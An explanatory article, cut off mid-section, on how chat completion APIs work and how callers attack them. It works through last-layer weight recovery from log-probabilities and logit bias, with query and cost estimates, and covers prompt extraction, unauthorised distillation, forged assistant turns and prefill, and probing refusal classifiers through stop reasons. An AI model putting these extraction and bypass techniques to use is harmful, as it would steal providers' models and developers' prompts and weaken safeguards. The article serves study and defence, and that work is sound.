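# How chat completion APIs shape model extraction and misuse

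## What a chat request contains and what the provider sends back

A chat completion API (application programming interface) lets a program send a conversation to a large language model and receive the next message. An API is a fixed set of requests that one company's software may make of another's. Chat completion APIs involve three parties. The provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, runs the model on its own machines. The developer pays for access and builds a product on it, such as a tax helper or a coding tool. The end user types into that product and usually never sees the API.

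The provider keeps the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Outsiders know the model only through what the API accepts and returns. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026), a review of 120 studies on the security of hosted models, lists what can come back: generated text, sometimes the probabilities of individual words, sometimes embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text), and the response time. Honest developers have good uses for all of these, but each also reveals something about the model, and a caller can send a great many requests.

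### From a list of messages to one sequence

Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, shows a typical GPT-5 request in its documentation. The request specifies the model and includes a list of two messages. The first has the role "developer" and contains the statement that the model is a helpful assistant. The second has the role "user" and contains a question about what to consider when writing a first Python API. Two other fields set the reasoning effort to medium and limit the output to 1,000 tokens. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or word fragments, and the provider bills by the token. A key in the request's header identifies the account to bill.

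The first of those messages is a system message, which contains the developer's instructions. Providers train their models to rank these above the end user's. OpenAI's newer models use the role name "developer" for this message. Anthropic long accepted it only in a separate field outside the list, but since May 2026 some of its models have also accepted system messages between later turns. The model's earlier replies have the role "assistant".

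A request can also contain many other fields. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat interface, lists fields for the randomness of the output, the strings at which generation should stop, and a schema that the answer must fit. It also lists a "safety identifier", which is a stable label, preferably a hash, for each of the developer's end users. This lets OpenAI trace abuse to one person even when thousands use the same product.

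A language model takes one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token, so the provider's server converts the list of messages into a single sequence using a fixed pattern called a chat template. For the Azure request, a typical template would write a marker that opens the developer's turn, then the instruction, then a closing marker. It would do the same for the user's question and end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model generates the reply from there. The markers are reserved tokens, and if an end user types the same characters, a well-built server encodes them as ordinary text.

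After this flattening, the roles remain only as markers. Zhou and colleagues point out that current models have no enforcement point between the developer's instructions, the end user's input and a web page the application has fetched, because all of them are tokens in the same sequence. Any priority the model gives the system message comes from training.

Template tokens also show up in the billed token count. In a sample response in Anthropic's *Messages examples*, the whole reply is "Hello!", but the usage record lists six output tokens. That text should need fewer, so the rest are presumably formatting that the caller never sees.

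### From scores to a sampled token

For the last position in the sequence, the model's final layer gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. Vocabularies commonly run to a hundred thousand entries or more. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With zᵢ for the logit of token i and T for the temperature, a number that the caller can set on some models, the probability of token i is

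pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that the vocabulary had only three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. At T = 0.5 each logit doubles before the exponential, and "yes" rises to 86.7%, with 11.7% for "no" and 1.6% for "maybe". At T = 2 the three come out at 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%. Low temperatures sharpen the distribution and high ones flatten it. The formula has no value at T = 0, where servers that accept the setting normally just take the highest-scoring token.

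Some APIs return the logarithms of these probabilities, the log-probabilities, for the K highest-scoring tokens at each position (the top-K). In the example at T = 1 they are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps between them are exactly the gaps between the logits, because taking the logarithm of the softmax subtracts the same constant from every score:

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A caller who sees log-probabilities knows the logits up to one unknown constant per position. The last layer computes all the logits at a position from a single, much shorter internal vector, whose length is the hidden dimension. Outsiders with enough accurate scores have used this fact to recover part of a model's weights.

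A second field, logit bias, lets the caller add a number to the logits of chosen tokens before sampling. OpenAI allows values from −100 to 100. In the example, adding 1 to "no" makes its logit equal to that of "yes", and each then has a probability of 46.8%. A bias of −100 effectively bans a token, and a bias of 100 almost always forces it. Developers use the field for tasks such as restricting a classifier to its permitted labels or suppressing an unwanted word. When log-probabilities are also available, a caller can use the bias to raise low-ranked tokens into the visible top-K and read scores that the provider would not otherwise have shown.

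Truncation comes next. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026), a paper on how much training text an API can leak, describes the usual pipeline in three steps: apply the softmax at the chosen temperature, set the probability of every token outside a selected group to zero, and rescale the rest to sum to one. "Top-k" sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. In the example, k = 2 removes "maybe" and rescales "yes" and "no" to 73.1% and 26.9%. "Top-p" sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities reach a total of p. A p of 0.8 would keep the same two tokens, since the probability of "yes" alone is below 0.8. With k = 1, the most likely token is always chosen, which is called "greedy" decoding.

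The server then draws one token at random according to the remaining probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. It repeats this until the model produces an end marker or the reply reaches its length limit. Reasoning models generate a long stretch of reasoning this way before the visible answer, and OpenAI's cap on completion tokens covers both the reasoning and the answer.

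Because the draw is random, the same request can produce different replies. OpenAI has deprecated its "seed" field, which offered only best-effort repeatability, and Google's *Content generation parameters* gives the same caveat about Google's seed. A caller who gets no log-probabilities can still estimate them by sending one request many times and counting the answers. A thousand draws at T = 1 would estimate the 66.5% probability of "yes" with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. This is slower and more expensive than using an API that returns the probability in its response.

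### What comes back

The response is a small structured record. In OpenAI's sample, it holds an identifier, the time, the model's name and a list of "choices", normally with one entry. Each choice contains the assistant's message, a field for log-probabilities (empty unless the caller has asked for them) and a finish reason, here "stop", which means the reply ended naturally. A usage record lists 19 prompt tokens and 10 completion tokens, for a total of 29. It also shows how many of the prompt tokens were already cached and how many of the completion tokens were used for reasoning. Anthropic's format has mostly the same information under different names.

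The stop reason can reveal information about a provider's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, runs safety classifiers on the request and during generation. If a classifier triggers a refusal, the response includes the stop reason "refusal" and a category. A developer can use the category to route the end user to other help, but a caller probing the limits of the policy also learns from it which classifier triggered the refusal.

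Callers can also tell from token counts how much reasoning a model generated, even when the provider returns none of it. Since May 2026, Anthropic has reported how many of the billed output tokens were reasoning, and OpenAI's usage record has a comparable entry.

### A service without memory

The basic interface is stateless, meaning that the server keeps no conversation between calls. The caller has to resend all the earlier questions and answers with each new question, so the tenth request carries the nine earlier exchanges. If the first request holds 5,000 tokens and each later one is 5,000 longer than the one before, the tenth carries 50,000 and all ten together carry 275,000. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's announcement of its newest models, lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, which makes the input cost $2.20. With caching, the server keeps its computation for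 a prefix it has already processed, and the provider charges $0.40 per million tokens to read it again. This saves time and would reduce the input cost to about $0.49, excluding any charge for writing the cache, but the caller still has to send the full text.

Whoever sends the history can also change it. Anthropic's documentation states that earlier assistant turns need not have come from Claude, and developers may write them by hand, for example to show the model the format they want. The model has no record of its own to check the history against, so if an assistant turn agrees to something, the model continues from a conversation in which it appears to have agreed. Anyone who holds the API key can edit the history this way, but the end user of a finished product normally cannot, because the developer's server assembles the list of messages.

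Anthropic has begun to restrict edits to the conversation history. On Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, it checks whether anything before a returned thinking block (its protected record of the model's reasoning) has changed since the model produced the block. The check applies by default only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, and a caller who removes the thinking blocks can still edit the rest of the history.

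### From text completion to sessions on the server

The stateless list of messages came between an earlier API design and a later one. OpenAI opened its first commercial language-model API, for GPT-3, in June 2020. The caller controlled the entire input, a single block of text that the model continued. There were no roles, so a developer who wanted a chatbot wrote out a dialogue as a script and let the model supply the next line.

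Chat completions followed in March 2023, together with the model behind ChatGPT. Callers no longer wrote the whole sequence directly, because the provider's template converted their messages into it. Other providers adopted a similar format. Some of them restored some of that control through prefill, a partial assistant message that the caller writes and the model must continue. Text completion has almost disappeared. OpenAI marks it as "legacy" and unsupported on the model page for *GPT-6 Astra*, released in September 2026, and Anthropic dropped its own version from its Python library in August 2026.

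Reasoning models and tool use then proved hard to fit into the chat format. When a model uses a tool, it replies with a structured request, such as a database query, and the developer's program carries it out and sends back the result. A task may take dozens of these rounds, and the provider wants to preserve the model's reasoning between them but would rather not show it. OpenAI introduced its Responses API for such work in March 2025 and now recommends it for new projects. GPT-6 Astra still accepts chat completions requests, but according to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, it can call tools only through Responses.

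These newer interfaces can keep state on the server. With Responses or Google's Interactions API, the caller can refer to an earlier exchange by its identifier and send only what is new, although both also accept a full history. Anthropic's Messages API remains stateless. Anthropic's stateful product is Claude Managed Agents, in public beta since April 2026, in which the provider runs the whole loop of model calls and tools as a session. A developer can start a session with up to 50 prepared events, but these can only be user messages or definitions of the desired outcome, so the developer cannot include forged assistant turns. Server-side state thus limits what a caller can invent, at least where the provider offers no stateless route to the same model, but all three providers still offer one.

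### What callers try to take

Callers can try to extract four things through these fields, the first of which is the model's weights. Parameter recovery means computing some of those weights from the model's outputs, and it depends on precise token scores.

A model's behaviour is easier to copy than its weights, because copying it requires only text. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, so that the new model imitates the original's answers without sharing any of its weights. The technique is not improper in itself, and OpenAI's chat interface has a "store" field that saves outputs for use in the company's own distillation product. Distillation is unauthorised when the provider forbids it, and providers commonly forbid using their models' outputs to build a competitor.

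A developer's hidden system message may reflect months of work on how a product should behave. The model can repeat this message because it is in the same token sequence as the end user's question. Recovering it against the developer's wishes is called prompt extraction.

Finally, a response can contain training text, because models reproduce some passages from their training data word for word. Liu and colleagues' examples include e-mails, code and long stretches of prose. They define extraction as the API generating a text that belongs to a protected set, whether or not the text was secret, so even a famous copyrighted novel counts. The injured party may be an author or a private person who has no dealings with the provider.

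A misuser wants the model's help with something harmful or forbidden, such as breaking into a computer network, rather than a copy of the model. Researchers and attackers continue to find ways past the safeguards against such requests. If the provider closes the account, a misuser loses access to the model, but someone who has extracted weights, a prompt or a large set of training answers keeps them. Anthropic makes roughly this distinction in the refusal categories of Claude Fable 5, using "cyber" and "bio" for dangerous help and "reasoning_extraction" for requests that break its terms on reverse engineering and duplicating outputs.

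The line is harder to see in traffic. A distillation campaign can consist of ordinary questions about algebra and contract law, each acceptable by itself, so a filter that checks requests one at a time has no reason to refuse any of them. Researchers have paid more attention to attempts to make a model break its rules. Zhou and colleagues classed 44.2% of their 120 studies under behavioural integrity, the goal that covers these attempts. The true share may well be higher, because they took only a representative sample of that part of the literature while trying to cover some smaller areas in full.

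### What the three providers expose in late 2026

Providers differ widely in which of these fields they offer. The comparison below is based on the providers' own documentation, except for Google's maximum of 20 log-probabilities, which comes from Liu and colleagues. A 2025 copy of Google's documentation listed a range of only 1 to 5.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities and maximum K | Up to 20 in Chat Completions; none on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol | None | Up to 20 through the older generateContent interface; none in Interactions |
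| Logit bias | −100 to 100; support varies by model | None documented | None listed |
| Prefill | None described | Rejected by Claude Opus 4.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5; accepted by older models | None listed |
| Reasoning returned | In Chat Completions, a token count only | Thinking blocks, empty by default on recent models, with a summary on request; never the raw text | Summary on request |
| Sampling controls | Temperature 0 to 2 and top-p; on GPT-6 models only with reasoning off | Temperature, top-p and top-k; Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 accept default values only | Temperature, top-p, top-k, penalties and seed |

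The entries do not show large differences between models from the same provider. OpenAI's reference page lists 20 log-probabilities as a general option and warns that support varies. In its GPT-6 guide, OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and log-probabilities from any request unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so the cheaper models can still return scores that the most capable one does not. The guide does not list logit bias among the fields to remove, so it is unclear whether a caller can still shift Astra's scores without seeing them. The guide predates GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026.

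Anthropic has moved in the same direction within a year. Its 2025 documentation presented prefill as a normal way to shape an answer, but the company stopped accepting it with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Since Opus 4.7 in April, non-default sampling settings have caused an error. Liu and colleagues say that callers can control Claude's decoding, but this is true only of the earlier models.

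*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Google's cloud platform in July 2025, presenting them as a view into the model's choices. A developer, LossFunctionary, later asked on Google's forum where they had gone in the new interface (*Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*), and was told that the omission was intended and simplified access to the single best answer. That reason concerns product design rather than security, so a withdrawn field is not necessarily a defence.

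The maximum K depends on the host as well as the model. Liu and colleagues put it at 20 for GPT-4 from OpenAI directly and at 5 through Azure. A caller who wants token scores can therefore choose among hosts and among a provider's older and cheaper models.

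## Recovering a model's last layer from token scores

Researchers have used token scores to compute the weights of the last layer of commercial language models, which produces the logits. Two teams found the method independently. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered this layer from two of OpenAI's older models for under $20. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used the method to estimate the size of gpt-3.5-turbo and to detect changes in models. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs, but the mathematics still applies to almost every language model in use.

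### Why the scores reveal the weights

The last layer is a matrix W. It has one row for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary and one column for each of the h entries in the hidden vector, where h is the hidden dimension. For any prompt, the earlier layers compute a hidden vector g, and the logits are

z = W g

To get the logit of one token, the model multiplies that token's row by g, entry by entry, and adds up the products.

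A model's hidden dimension, h, is far smaller than its vocabulary size, l. Carlini and colleagues give the example of Meta's LLaMA models, which have hidden dimensions from 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens. A few thousand numbers therefore determine every entry of a much longer logit vector. This means every possible logit vector lies in an h-dimensional subspace of an l-dimensional space, much as every point on a tabletop lies in one plane of a three-dimensional room.

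A model with h = 2 and l = 4 is small enough to work through by hand. Let the rows of W for the tokens A, B, C and D be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts might then give these values:

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Logits of A, B, C, D (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3, 3) |
| 2 | (1, 3) | (1, 3, 4, −1) |
| 3 | (3, −1) | (3, −1, 2, 7) |

The third logit vector is twice the first minus the second. Any later one would also be a combination of the first two, because two independent vectors span a two-dimensional space. The rank of a collection is the number of independent vectors in it. As the caller collects more responses, the rank grows until it reaches h.

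To find the rank, the caller stacks the responses into a matrix and applies the singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD splits a matrix into independent directions and gives each a size, called its singular value. For the three toy vectors, the singular values are 9.05, 5.58 and 0. Two are above zero, so h is 2. With a real model, rounding errors turn the zeros into small positive numbers, so Carlini and colleagues estimate h from the largest ratio between one singular value and the next.

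The method was tested on six open models with known hidden dimensions. On Pythia-1.4B, the number of large singular values stopped growing at 2,048, the true value. The estimate was within one of the correct dimension for every model except GPT-2 Small, where it was 757 instead of 768 because that model barely uses the other 11 dimensions.

The same responses also give the weights W, up to multiplication by an unknown matrix. If the caller puts the first two toy vectors side by side as columns, the resulting matrix has rows (2, 1), (1, 3), (3, 4) and (3, −1). This matrix equals W G, where G is the unknown two-by-two matrix whose columns are the secret hidden vectors. For a larger matrix of responses Q, with SVD Q = U Σ Vᵀ, the product U Σ is also W times an unknown h-by-h matrix. Using more than h responses this way improves numerical precision.

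The multiplication preserves linear relations between the rows of W, but not their lengths or angles. In both W and the recovered matrix, the row for C is the sum of the rows for A and B, and the row for D is twice A's row minus B's. The rows for A and B are perpendicular in W, but not in the recovered matrix. For a model with h = 2,048 and a vocabulary of 50,000, W has about 102 million entries and the unknown G has about 4.2 million, or about 4% as many.

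Extra queries cannot fully determine the last layer, W. For any invertible matrix G, a model with last layer WG and hidden vectors multiplied by the inverse of G would give the same logits for every prompt. Real transformers allow fewer such substitutions because they scale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last layer. Even so, Carlini and colleagues proved that an unknown rotation always remains.

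### Getting full logit vectors from a top-five list

The method described so far requires complete logit vectors, and Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API that returned them. But OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the top five tokens and let callers set a logit bias for up to 300 tokens, and callers could combine these two features to reconstruct the vectors.

Take a prompt whose most likely token is r, the reference token. The caller adds a bias B to another token, i, large enough to lift it into the top five. The response then contains both log-probabilities:

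yᵢ = zᵢ + B − S

yᵣ = zᵣ − S

S is the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentials after the bias. The caller does not know S, and it changes whenever the biased tokens change. But it is the same for both tokens in one response, so it cancels when the caller subtracts the first equation from the second:

zᵣ − zᵢ = yᵣ − yᵢ + B

(The formula printed by Carlini and colleagues has the wrong sign before B. The version in Finlayson and colleagues' paper agrees with this one.)

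In the earlier example, the logits were 2 for "yes", 1 for "no" and 0 for "maybe". If the API shows only the top two tokens, it normally omits "maybe". Adding a bias of 5 to "maybe" makes the top two tokens "maybe", with a log probability of −0.066, and "yes", with −3.066. The identity then gives −3.066 + 0.066 + 5 = 2, which is the true gap between the logits of "yes" and "maybe".

When the API returns five tokens, one is the reference token and the other four are biased tokens. Each request therefore yields four new logits, or one logit per quarter query. If the API returns K tokens, each logit takes 1/(K − 1) queries. The recovered logits are correct up to one additive constant per prompt, which the caller can remove by subtracting each vector's average from all its entries. This step is linear, so it cannot raise the rank above h.

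For h = 2,048 and l = 50,000, a full vector takes 12,500 requests. The caller needs 2,048 such vectors, for a total of 25.6 million requests. Finding h alone takes just over a million, because the caller only has to read the scores of slightly more than h tokens for each of slightly more than h prompts. The time needed depends on the account's rate limit, and a later section calculates it.

Carlini and colleagues also looked at APIs that return only the top token's log-probability. The caller can put a bias of −1 on some other token and measure how much the top token's probability rises. In the example, a bias of −1 on "maybe" raises "yes" from 66.5% to 70.5%, so the caller can calculate that "maybe" had a probability of 9.0% before the bias. This method is much less precise because, for very unlikely tokens, the rounding error is larger than the change.

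An API that returns no log-probabilities still leaks logits if it accepts a logit bias. Under greedy decoding, the caller can raise the bias on a token until the output switches to that token. The bias at the switching point equals the gap between that token's logit and the original top token's. A binary search finds this point by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Searching over many tokens at once is faster, because each output shows that one token's biased logit was at least as high as all the others.

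The table lists the precision and cost per logit that Carlini and colleagues measured. The last column multiplies that cost by the 102.4 million logits in the example above.

| Visible log-probabilities | Method | Precision | Queries per logit | Queries for the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five | Reference token | 23.0 bits | 0.25 | 26 million |
| Top five | All five places used for new tokens | 11.5 bits | 0.64 | 66 million |
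| Top one | Bias of −1 | 6.1 bits | 1.0 | 102 million |
| None | Binary search, one token at a time | 7.2 bits | 10.0 | 1.02 billion |
| None | Best search over many tokens | 18.0 bits | 3.7 | 379 million |

The second method should need only 0.2 queries per logit, but it is numerically unstable, and the repeated queries made it worse than the simpler method. The best search without log-probabilities comes within about one query per logit of a theoretical minimum that the team derived under simplified assumptions. An attacker would therefore gain little from a better search unless they knew more about how logits are distributed.

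### What the two teams found in 2024

Carlini and colleagues ran the reference-token method on five OpenAI models available on 1 January 2024. They had OpenAI's permission, and one team member worked there.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
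| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden dimensions were correct and asked the team not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo. For ada and babbage, the team also recovered W and compared it with the true weights, after choosing the h-by-h matrix that best aligned the two. The root-mean-square error was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. In its tests on open models, random weights gave an error of about 0.02. The team did not extract the full layer of the other three models, to protect the weights, and it deleted the data it had collected.

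The chat format increased the number of tokens the attack needed. In principle, a request that reveals four new logits needs only two tokens, one in the prompt and one in the reply, or half a token per logit. But gpt-3.5-turbo added seven tokens of overhead to every request, which raised the total to 2.25 tokens per logit. The attack could spread this overhead over a longer reply by using a large bias to make the model repeat one token and a smaller bias to keep four other tokens in the top five. One request then gave four new scores at every position of the reply.

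Finlayson and colleagues had no such arrangement with OpenAI, and they also had to deal with the API sometimes returning slightly different scores for the same request. They assumed that each prompt had a small set of possible score vectors, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. By leaving two tokens unbiased in every request, they could use the difference between those tokens' scores to tell which vector a response came from. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a hidden dimension of 4,096 and four possible vectors per prompt, they estimated that mapping the whole subspace would cost $2,724, compared with $512 without the randomness.

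"Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information" reports an analysis of nearly 6,000 vectors collected from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024. Their singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. The paper treats this as an upper limit on the model's hidden dimension, since corrupted responses can add false dimensions but never remove real ones. Its guess for the true value is 4,096, because hidden dimensions are traditionally powers of two.

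That guess is less well supported than the measurement. Some models have hidden dimensions that aren't powers of two, including OpenAI's babbage-002 (1,536) and two of the LLaMA models (5,120 and 6,656). If the true dimension were 4,096, about 500 of the collected vectors would also have to be faulty to produce a measurement of 4,600. Finlayson and colleagues also suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo used about 7 billion parameters per token, like most known models with a hidden dimension of 4,096, but this depends on the same guess.

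Their method for detecting updates needs no such assumption. In the toy model, C's logit is always the sum of A's and B's, and D's is always twice A's minus B's. If the provider replaces the last layer, these equations will generally not hold for new outputs. If the outputs for a fixed prompt change but the equations still hold, the last layer is the same and something else has changed, such as a hidden system message or an earlier part of the model. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on saved training stages of Pythia-70M, a small open model. An output from one stage did not lie in the subspaces of the stages just before and after it.

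### What the stolen layer is worth

The last layer is a small part of a large model. LLaMA 65B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 8,192, so its last layer has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Nobody can run the model with this layer alone. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it and left open whether such attacks threaten providers more than distillation already does.

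Competitors can use the hidden dimension to estimate a model's size, which providers often keep secret. The scores can also reveal other design choices, such as how the model scales its hidden vector. Transformers commonly use either LayerNorm or RMSNorm for this. LayerNorm also centres the vector, which removes one dimension in a way that a caller can detect. Carlini and colleagues found this sign of LayerNorm in both ada and babbage.

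A map of the subspace also makes later queries cheaper. In the toy model, a caller who knows the two rules can compute the logits of C and D from those of A and B. In a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden dimension of 4,096, the caller can read about 4,096 logits for a new prompt and compute the rest, at about one twenty-fourth of the cost of reading them all. The caller can also share the map with others, who then don't have to pay to build it.

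Cheaper access to full score vectors helps with prompt extraction. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025) trained a model to reconstruct hidden prompts from the token probabilities over several steps of a reply. They used the low-dimensional structure to compress these probabilities. Their method exactly recovered 2 to 3.5 times as many prompts as earlier methods, in one case raising the rate from 17% to 60%. For a developer with a secret system message, this kind of prompt extraction matters more than theft of the layer.

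Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2024 that the leak did more good than harm. Customers could use it to check whether a provider had quietly changed a model or a company was passing off someone else's open model as its own. They saw no need for providers to change their APIs. A provider could reasonably object, because the same access also makes full scores cheaper for people who want to extract prompts or train a copy.

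### Possible defences and what the providers changed

Removing logit bias would stop every version of the attack described so far, but developers use it to constrain answers and to imitate the effects of fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). Carlini and colleagues therefore suggested replacing it with a block-list, which would let developers ban tokens but not adjust their scores.

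A provider that uses a block-list would also have to report log-probabilities from before the ban, or none at all. If the API computes them after the ban, banning a token raises the probabilities of the others, just as a negative bias does. In the example, banning "maybe" raises "yes" from 66.5% to 73.1%, so an attacker can again calculate that "maybe" had 9.0%.

Another option is to keep both the logit bias and log-probability fields but reject requests that use them together. OpenAI did something similar in 2023 with "echo", a parameter that returned the prompt along with the reply. Callers could combine it with log-probabilities to get scores for every position in a long prompt, so OpenAI blocked the combination but still allowed each parameter by itself. Blocking the combination of logit bias and log-probabilities makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it, because the binary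 search needs no log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues put the increase at about tenfold, though the figures in their table of methods imply about fifteenfold.

Providers could also add noise to the scores, but they would have to reuse the same noise when a prompt is repeated, or callers could average it away. Noise protects the weights better than it protects the hidden dimension. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, tested this on a toy model with h = 64. The error in the recovered weights grew in proportion to the noise, but the estimate of h was still exactly 64 when the noise was as large as the logits. Rounding the weights, which providers already do to save memory, does not help either. When Carlini and colleagues stored the weights of LLaMA 7B in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, the attack found the same hidden dimension with the same number of queries.

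A provider could remove the cause by splitting the model's last layer into two parts, with a nonlinear step between them and an intermediate vector longer than the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 100,000, the second part would need more than ten billion weights, which is impractical. It is easier to add false dimensions to a finished model. The provider appends extra columns to W, small enough not to affect the answers, and puts random noise in the matching entries of the hidden vector. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look as if it had 1,024 dimensions this way. This disguises the width but leaves the real columns in place. Finlayson and colleagues suggested designs without the bottleneck, including models that read text as bytes and so have a very small vocabulary, but a provider would have to train such a model from scratch.

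Carlini and colleagues also considered a per-prompt limit on logit-bias requests, which the later section on rate limits covers. They tried noise, rounding and false dimensions only on open models and on scores they had already collected. Testing defences outside production services is common. In Zhou and colleagues' sample of 120 studies, researchers tested defences on production services less than half as often as they tested attacks.

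After the disclosure, OpenAI changed its API so that logit bias no longer affected the top log-probabilities it returned, though callers could still use both fields. Callers could no longer push a token into the visible list by biasing it, which stopped the reference-token and top-one methods but not the binary search. Google also changed its API, though Carlini and colleagues do not say how. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on the cost of the remaining attack, and warned that this protection weakens once someone has mapped a model's subspace and shared the result.

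Since then, providers have made scores harder to obtain on their newest models. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes OpenAI as the only major commercial provider still offering log-probabilities, on a handful of models and through awkward workarounds. The paper overlooks Google, which had announced log-probabilities for Gemini three months earlier. GPT-6 Astra returns no log-probabilities, and even the binary search may fail on it, because the search needs greedy decoding and callers cannot set the temperature. Neither of the 2024 teams attacked a reasoning model.

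### Attempts to go further since 2025

Some later work tries to recover the same layer more exactly. Because the model scales its hidden vectors to a fixed length, they all lie on a sphere, and multiplying by W turns that sphere into an ellipsoid. A caller who can find the ellipsoid's shape knows W except for a rotation. For h = 2,048, this reduces the number of unknown values from about 4.2 million to 2.1 million.

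The cost is much higher because fitting an ellipsoid takes about h²/2 logit vectors instead of h. Finlayson and colleagues estimated in 2025 that collecting them would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. Computation time is another obstacle, since it grows with the sixth power of h. The team recovered the ellipsoid of a model with one million parameters and a hidden dimension of 64. They estimated by extrapolating from small cases that a 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years, though they warned against trusting the exact figure. They proposed using this difficulty to verify outputs. A provider could give the ellipsoid to a trusted third party, who could check whether a set of scores came from that model.

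Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover layers below the last one. Once callers know the last layer up to a rotation, they can compute the hidden vectors up to the same rotation. But the layers below are nonlinear, so the rank argument no longer works. Callers also cannot choose the inputs to those layers directly, since the API accepts only tokens.

Khilar argues that part of the obstacle is missing information, which a better algorithm could not supply. In one of his toy models, 87.5% of the weights in one matrix could change without affecting any output, because the inputs used only 8 of the 64 dimensions those weights acted on. A real model probably uses more of its dimensions, so the share could be much smaller. Some uncertainty would remain even then, because a layer can contain extra units that cancel each other out.

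Researchers have made more progress by assuming access that a chat API does not give. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each position draws on the others. They assumed that the caller could submit any vectors and read a numerical output. With one input vector, attention can draw only on that vector, so the output directly reveals one set of weights. With two, the softmax reduces to a simple function that the caller can invert, and each answer becomes a linear equation in the remaining weights. For vectors of length d, this takes on the order of d² queries. The method covers a single attention unit, or "head". Large models normally have several heads, and the team proved that different weights can then give identical outputs, so recovery is impossible without further assumptions.

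The other main component of a transformer layer is the feed-forward block. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) attacked these blocks in small image classifiers. They changed the input slightly in many directions and measured how the output curved, because each hidden unit adds curvature along the direction of its own weights. With 8,193 queries, they recovered these directions with an average cosine similarity above 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. After fitting the remaining weights, they put their copy of the block into the classifier, which then matched the original's answer more than 92% of the time. Rounding and noise protected the block only until Hasan and Vassilev adjusted the size of their input changes.

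In those experiments, the input to the block had 64 entries. By the same formula, one such set of measurements would take about 33.6 million queries for an input of 4,096 entries. More importantly, Hasan and Vassilev sent their inputs straight to the block and read its raw output. They suggest that attackers could do this where companies run parts of a model separately, but a chat API allows neither. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) attacks another type of feed-forward block and also requires this access. None of these studies recovers a second layer through a text API.

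The log-probabilities of many tokens after many different texts also form a matrix of approximately low rank. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) proved that, for any model with this property, an efficient algorithm can learn to generate text with nearly the same probabilities, using only queries that return logits. The algorithm copies the model's behaviour without finding its weights, so it is closer to distillation than to parameter recovery. The result is theoretical, and a caller would still need an API that returns token scores.

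## What a shortened list of token scores still reveals

The length of the visible list, K, matters more now that OpenAI's callers can no longer use logit bias to push tokens into it. OpenAI and DeepSeek both cap K at 20, according to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), a paper on how models handle questions about chance. A list of 20 omits almost the whole vocabulary, but usually a much smaller share of the probability.

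### Which distributions fit the visible scores

In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ask which complete probability distributions are consistent with a top-K response. They call the set of these distributions the identified set, a term from econometrics, and measure its size by the largest total variation distance between any two members. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no tokens in common.

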